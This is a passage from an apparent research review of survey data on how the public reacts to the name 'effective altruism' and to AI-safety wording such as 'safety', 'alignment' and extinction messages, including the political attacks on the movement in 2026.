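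The last row comes from the second wave of Pulse, Rethink Priorities' repeated survey of US adults on giving, causes, AI and effective altruism. Rethink Priorities ran the first wave with 4,890 people between July and September 2024. Both waves included an invented term to check for false claims of recognition. *Wave 2 of Pulse* (Jamie Elsey and Moss, 2025) reports that 8% of respondents claimed to have heard of the invented "Globally Neutral Advocacy", while only 5% claimed to have heard of "longtermism". The figure for "effective giving" was 21%, but most of those people had probably taken the phrase literally and not encountered the movement.

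Of the respondents who knew effective altruism, 65–70% were positive about it and 20–28% were negative, depending on the standard. They made up only 1–2% of the 5,600 surveyed, or about 56 to 112 people, so the margin of error on a figure like 65% is roughly 9 to 12 points either way, before any allowance for weighting. Under the stringent standard, those who had heard of FTX rated effective altruism at 4.4, compared with 5.6 among those who hadn't. The scandal may have caused that gap, but people who follow financial news may also differ in other ways.

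At the end of the survey, respondents who had never heard of effective altruism read a short description of it as using evidence to find the best ways of doing good. The description gave the example of comparing charities and listed global poverty, factory farming and long-term risks such as AI. Of these respondents, 57% reacted positively, 36% were neutral and 7% were negative. Among Democrats 67% were positive, compared with 50% of Republicans. Support had fallen slightly since 2024, most among Republicans, older people and people with less education. The party gap therefore existed, and may have been growing, before the political attacks of 2026.

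Rethink Priorities also found that women and Black and Hispanic adults liked the description more than average but were less likely to have heard of the movement. The researchers cautioned that these groups might like other movements even more. A survey of typical members would have missed them, which is a practical reason to sample the whole public, as Moss had recommended to Grilo. A reader of Rethink Priorities' Pulse reports said the low awareness figures had led his organisation to commission similar research in the Netherlands and shift some resources towards raising awareness.

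If 1–2% of Americans knew the movement in 2025, then about 15 to 29 of the 1,453 people in the first tagline study did, and 10 to 20 of the 1,006 in the second. Nearly everyone else was reacting to unfamiliar words, with no earlier impression from friends, podcasts or news to influence their answers. The studies are therefore good tests of first impressions but less good at predicting how visitors to effectivealtruism.org will react, since many of them visit because they heard the name elsewhere.

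YouGov's 2023 poll has a related problem. It found that 81% of people who said they knew effective altruism approved of it. If 22% claimed to know it and only about 3% really did, roughly six in seven of those who claimed to know it were also giving a first impression.

### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

In mid-September 2026, an account of the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that several leading figures in AI had just called for slower development because of catastrophic risks, and that the administration was pushing back. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". David Sacks, Trump's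 former chief AI adviser, described groups linked to effective altruism as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". President Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had used the name as an insult in an earlier dispute over the military's access to models made by the AI company Anthropic. In a statement reproduced in the forum post *Department of War*, he accused the company of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism and mocked its terms of service as "defective altruism". Anthropic's chief executive and president have not called themselves effective altruists, though Scribner noted that many of its early staff and funders had close ties to the movement.

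Critics on the left also attacked the movement, but with different complaints. Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, agreed with Trump that it deserved criticism, but thought its excesses went far beyond warnings about AI. Gyauch-Lewis's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (2026) charged that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement to justify an oligarchy. The attacks continued in December, when Atwell (2026) published *The Inhumanity of Effective Altruism* on the conservative site Townhall. In *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* (2026), the economist Elizabeth Scharpf objected to the movement's claim to novelty, since effective altruists did not invent cost-effective philanthropy. City officials in Zurich had taken offence at the word "effective" for much the same reason years before.

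Some readers now associated the name with a single cause. In October, Olvera (2026) complained in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that a movement that had paid for bed nets was now known for saying that AI will kill everyone, a view many of its members reject. Pulse's description had presented the movement mainly through its work on charities and mentioned AI only as one example at the end, which is almost the reverse of what people hear when they first learn of effective altruism from the Pentagon.

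Whether the attacks turned the public against the movement is unclear. Peter Singer, whose work helped inspire it, wrote on 20 October that effective altruism "enjoys majority support" among people familiar with its tenets. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, Singer (2026) cited an Economist article from the start of that month, but didn't give a percentage, question wording or sample size, or say how the pollsters had established who was familiar with the tenets.

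Singer's claim is plausible, because every earlier measure also found a majority, though each covered a different group: 81% of people who told YouGov they knew the movement, 65–70% of people in Pulse who could explain it, and 57% of people in Pulse who had just read a description. A poll of people who only say they are familiar with the movement would mostly measure goodwill towards the words "effective" and "altruism", and a poll of people who can explain the idea would need a very large sample. Without an earlier result from the same question, Singer's claim also can't show whether support had risen or fallen since September.

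Other polls from that autumn measured attitudes to AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported a survey from 18 to 21 September, days after the department's post, in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) cited a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and wondered whether the administration was giving the movement its biggest platform ever. People can fear AI while disliking effective altruism or never having heard of it, so neither poll is much evidence of how they react to the name.

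The collapse of FTX in 2022 gives some idea of how far the 2026 attacks may have spread the name "effective altruism". Reporters repeatedly linked the exchange's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, to the movement. In early 2025, 20% of US adults still said they had heard of him, but no more than 2% could give even a loose account of effective altruism. The 2026 attacks might reach more people because this time officials targeted the movement itself, or they might fade as quickly as most political news.

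### What this does to the earlier ratings

The 2024 and 2025 ratings record how people reacted to names that were new to them. They now predict reactions less reliably, and how much less depends on how many people connect "effective altruism" with politics. Suppose the attacks reach a fifth of adults, about the share who had heard of Bankman-Fried, and those people rate "effective altruism" one point lower on a seven-point scale. The average would then fall by 0.2 points. In the British pilot, only 0.35 points separated "AI safety" from "effective giving", so a shift of that size could change the order of names with close scores. It wouldn't bring "effective altruism" down to the level of "longtermism", which scored almost a full point below "effective giving".

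The average rating might not change at all if Republicans come to like the name less because Trump's officials attack it, and Democrats come to like it more for the same reason. Criticism from the left makes it harder to predict how Democrats would react. A sample weighted by party would give the right national average but hide the difference between the parties, so anyone who repeats the tests in the United States should report each party's ratings separately.

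The 2024 comparisons between "effective altruism" and alternatives such as "effective giving" are the most likely to have changed, because officials attacked the first name and ignored the second. "Do the most good" and "do good better" were both presented as descriptions of effective altruism, and the questions about learning more named it each time. The difference between their scores should therefore stay the same if hostility to the name lowers both equally. It would shrink if people who dislike the movement gave every tagline the lowest possible score. Moss reported results for the second study by age, sex and student status, but not by party.

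Later waves of Pulse will also need careful interpretation. Its stringent standard for awareness counts people who know effective altruism only through a scandal or a controversial figure, so if awareness jumps after 2026, some of the newly aware may know little more than that the Pentagon is against it. Since 2024, Pulse has also tracked how people who are unaware of effective altruism react to a description of it. This group will increasingly consist of people who don't follow the news, so its average reaction could change between waves even if nobody has changed their mind.

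## Wording about AI: "safety", "risk" and "extinction", 2017 to 2026

"AI safety" had the highest mean rating that Rethink Priorities reported in the 2024 British pilot, 6.00 out of 7. People who work on AI safety have nevertheless argued for years about whether to call it that. No known Rethink Priorities study compares "AI safety" directly with "AI risk", so the evidence on wording comes from tests of descriptions, statements and campaign messages.

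### "Accidents", "alignment" and "existential safety"

In *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms*, Sharkey (2017) urged people in the field to say "AI accidents" instead of "AI risk" wherever it fitted. The term covers unintended harm from any badly designed AI system, whether a self-driving car that crashes, a household robot that cooks the cat when told to "cook something for dinner", or a superintelligent machine with a badly specified goal. Sharkey thought "AI risk" made listeners picture only the superintelligent machine, so that someone who worried about biased algorithms but not about extinction would reject "AI risk" altogether. If both sides talked about accidents, they would disagree only about how large the accidents could get. "Accident" also implies no malice, which might make the danger sound less like science fiction.

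Commenters on the proposal were divided. One objected that an accident is a departure from a system's normal behaviour, whereas the field mainly fears an advanced system that does exactly what its designers specified, with terrible results. Another expected computing departments to relabel their research as AI safety if there was money in it, as chemists had relabelled theirs "nanotech". A third thought AI researchers would readily agree to prevent accidents but would be thinking only of cars.

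"AI safety" already had some of these problems. David Krueger (2026), in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, recalls that people worried about extinction adopted the term around 2015. He thinks they wanted to make their concern more respectable by including problems such as how to stop self-driving cars from crashing. This partly worked. When Krueger became a research director at the UK's AI Safety Institute, his fellow director called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "AI existential safety" researcher. Krueger says his community had popularised "AI existential safety" to counter this dilution of "AI safety".

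"Safety" also came to include keeping chatbots from being offensive. One forum writer guessed, based on conversations rather than a survey, that almost everyone wants chatbots to withhold recipes for poison, but that many people would strongly object to a ban on jokes about religious figures. The writer wanted the field to stop calling both restrictions "safety".

"Alignment" originally had the narrower meaning of getting an AI to want what its makers or users want. An AI researcher wrote in *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* that they preferred "alignment" because "safety" led people to think that building a harmless but useless AGI would count as success. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any mental work a person can.) The researcher added that "alignment" was losing its meaning too and that they might soon need another word.

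In his 2021 thesis, Krueger described "alignment" as more specific to existential risk than "safety". In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, he writes that when chatbots became products, researchers began to use "alignment" for getting a model to do what users ask, though a model can fail at that simply because it doesn't know how. By 2026, a researcher was telling him that they "just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger also thinks the word "alignment" makes the situation look better than it is. A company can call its model aligned without being able to prove it, and an AI that faithfully serves a company or a group planning a coup could still cause a disaster.

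Governments also changed their vocabulary. In 2025 the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026 the White House ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. Krueger links some of the rebranding as "AI security" to attempts by the Trump administration and technology companies to associate "safety" with "wokeness". No public test of these official names is known.

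### Study 1: eight causes without their names

In Study 1 of the 2024 pilots, Rethink Priorities tested two descriptions of AI work. It showed about 1,400 US adults one description of each of eight causes, without naming the causes. For each cause, respondents were randomly assigned either a moderate description or one that the team expected to be more controversial, so about 700 people saw each version. They rated how much they liked or disliked "a movement that promotes giving resources to this area" on the usual seven-point scale.

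| Cause | Moderate description, shortened | "Controversial" description, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk | Make advanced AI safe through research and regulation | Prevent threats from advanced AI that could lead to human extinction |
| Climate change | Address warming and use less fossil fuel | Develop carbon capture or geoengineering |
| Digital sentience | Reduce the risk of harm to possible advanced AIs | Promote the wellbeing of future digital minds that may be conscious |
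| Farmed animals | Reduce suffering in factory farms and promote alternatives | End factory farming and campaign against eating animal products |
| Global health | Improve healthcare and incomes for the poorest people | Fund the best-evidenced help, such as malaria nets and cash |
| Invertebrates | Improve the welfare of farmed shrimp and bees | Improve the welfare of insects and others by changing farming and pest control |
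| Pandemics | Strengthen health systems against outbreaks | Reduce the risk of pandemics, including man-made ones, that could destroy humanity |
| Wild animals | Help wild animals that are sick or starving | Reduce suffering in nature, perhaps by genetic engineering |

People generally liked the controversial versions less. The gap was large for digital sentience and factory farming, but not apparent for climate change or pandemics. The team gives the AI ratings only in a chart, and its discussion doesn't include AI among the causes with a large gap or no apparent gap, so the gap for AI was probably in between. Democrats tended to like every cause more than Republicans did, especially climate change.

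The pandemic result also bears on AI because it shows that mentioning everyone dying doesn't always make a cause less popular. People liked the controversial description of pandemic work, which mentioned "the destruction of humanity", about as much as the one about health systems. Rethink Priorities suggested that after Covid-19 such language may sound less alarmist about pandemics than about other threats.

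Even a clear preference for the moderate AI description would not show that "AI safety" is a better name than "AI risk", because respondents saw neither name and neither description contained the word "risk". The moderate description promised research and regulation, which are popular in their own right. *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) estimated that 70% of US adults favoured regulating AI. The controversial description mentioned extinction and gave no method for preventing it. To separate the effects of mentioning regulation and extinction, researchers would need four descriptions: one with only regulation, one with only extinction, one with both and one with neither.

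A simpler test of the names would give everyone the same description, labelled at random as either "AI safety" or "AI risk reduction". Study 2 did this with "existential risk reduction" and "global catastrophic risk reduction". With 700 people per label and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a difference in average ratings of more than about 0.16 points would be statistically significant, before allowing for weighting.

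### A majority for a statement about extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of AI researchers and executives: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Days later, Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,407 US adults about it. In *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, Jamie Elsey and Moss (2023) estimated that 59% of the population agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. When the question was about support rather than agreement, 58% were in favour and 22% opposed.

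These are estimates for the whole population from a statistical model. The researchers first estimated how answers varied with traits such as age, education, party and state. They then predicted the answers of each kind of person and weighted each prediction by the number of such people in the country.

The word "extinction" didn't prevent majority agreement, but people can agree that a risk deserves priority without expecting the disaster or thinking about it much. Rethink Priorities also asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was around 1% and the median was 15%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 26%. About 68% of adults said that in their daily lives they worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all.

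The team then asked a new sample of 1,101 people to explain their answers. Moss and Sleegers (2023), in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed, and one explanation could count under several themes:

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
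| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |

(The team's later press release gives 7.9% for "not yet", but that is the share who mentioned both "not yet" and other priorities.)

Many of the objections were to the comparison in the statement. One respondent wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". This fits an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, in which an estimated 42% of adults picked nuclear war as the most likely cause of human extinction and only 4% picked AI. Others who disagreed with the statement named climate change, which wasn't in it. Among those who disagreed, 43.3% of younger people put other priorities first, compared with 27.8% of older people.

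Of all participants, about 11% disagreed and mentioned other priorities (0.36 × 342 ÷ 1,101), while about 7% disagreed and said AI would not cause extinction. The sample was unweighted, so these figures describe only the participants. Rethink Priorities cautioned that people may not know their real reasons, and that someone who gives up one objection may find another. It proposed testing messages with and without mention of extinction, and with and without a comparison to other threats. Dropping the comparison might win over some people who rank nuclear war higher, but it might also make the danger from AI sound smaller than the signatories believe it is.

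In Pulse's first wave, in 2024, people rated a statement that AI ethics, meaning problems such as biased algorithms and loss of privacy, should take priority over more speculative harms. Advocates who focus on ethics and advocates who focus on extinction have sometimes disparaged each other's work, but the public didn't pick a side. Jamie Elsey and Moss (2024), in *Pulse 2024*, found that people who agreed with the statement also tended to agree that AI poses a significant danger to humanity, with a correlation of 0.49.

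For the second wave, in early 2025, the team wrote another version of the ethics statement that left out the contrast with speculative harms. Jamie Elsey and Moss (2025), in *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)*, reported the average agreement on a scale from −3 to +3:

| Position | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Ethics, with no comparison | 1.4 |
| AI poses significant danger | 1.2 |
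| Ethics over speculative harms | 1.0 |
| Accelerate AI development | −0.3 |

About 1,400 people saw each version of the ethics statement. If answers had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.11 points, so the 0.4-point gain is not noise. People seem to have been more willing to endorse a concern when they didn't have to rank it above another. The same may be true of the CAIS statement, although "alongside" is a milder comparison than "over".

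### Jobs, children and extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 people in the United States which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

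This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from giving every message a high score. It also collects a lot of data, since each message appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18). Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by the three about children, which scored similarly to each other. Messages about existential risk did worst. According to the paper's abstract, this held "across all demographics", but in the detailed results existential risk was worst or second worst for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

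Three messages also cover only a little of what one could say about a theme. Mental health did badly largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was about zero, meaning people picked the other two as best about as often as worst. A different message about extinction might also have done better, though probably not as well as the messages about jobs.

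Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the result to people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth and their lack of personal experience of an AI takeover. They acknowledge that they have not tested these explanations for AI. They recommend campaigning on jobs and children, then steering the concern towards measures that would also reduce catastrophic risks, such as independent audits and safety testing before release. They admit that such a campaign could get no further than age limits for chatbots. Campaigning on jobs may also be difficult because people in their focus groups cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected them to political action, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

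A very different audience responded differently to a longer argument about extinction. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. After his 13-minute talk came about 35 minutes of conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

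Agreement with the CAIS statement rose from 93% to 96%, a difference of about three people. Strong agreement rose more, from 73% to 85%. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

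The attendees had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and only about half of the roughly 180 completed both surveys. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 70% of US voters agreed with the same statement and a 2024 survey in which only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did. The audience was unusual even for Harvard. Some may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and no comparison group heard a different talk. The survey is reasonable evidence that an hour of argument can change the views of interested newcomers, at least for that evening. It can't show how many people would become interested after reading one sentence about extinction, which is closer to what the message test measured.

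### Why a popular name can go with a weak message

The high rating for "AI safety" and the last place for existential risk come from surveys that asked different questions. British respondents rated how much they liked a field of work, and few people dislike the idea of making something safe. American respondents chose which message would make them act, and people may approve of a cause without acting on it.

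The methods also differ. Respondents can give every item 6 out of 7 on a rating scale, but maximum difference scaling makes them choose a least compelling message even if they find all four convincing. If a respondent would rate the jobs message 7, two others 6.5 and the extinction message 6, the extinction message would count as the worst of the four, although its rating equals the British average for "AI safety". The message test therefore shows that existential risk was less motivating than jobs, but not that it put people off.

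People who approve of "AI safety" may also not be thinking of extinction. They could take the name to mean rules for chatbots or self-driving cars. This breadth, which specialists complain about, may be one reason the public likes the name. If so, an organisation that works only on extinction can't assume that people who like the name would like its work as much. Researchers could check by asking respondents what they think an AI safety organisation does.

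People can also believe AI is dangerous and still ignore a message about it. In the second wave of Pulse, Rethink Priorities found that adults agreed on average that AI poses significant danger, yet 56% worried about it only a little or not at all. Attitudes toward AI have since become more negative. In June 2026, 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults concerned about AI*. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that 30% were angry about AI in August 2026, up from 19% in late 2024. A message test from October 2025 may therefore already understate how many people would act on a warning about AI, though neither poll shows whether concern about extinction has grown relative to concern about jobs.

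Rethink Priorities has planned a comparison that would help groups decide whether to present themselves in terms of AI or effective altruism. Moss wrote on Manifund in March 2025 that the team had planned studies comparing "broad EA vs AI Safety". After publishing the website tests that October, he said the team was developing its next studies, which would probably focus on "AI vs general EA framings". No results are known to have appeared by early December 2026. If the team collected its data before September, when the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism and AI safety together, it would need to repeat at least part of the study.
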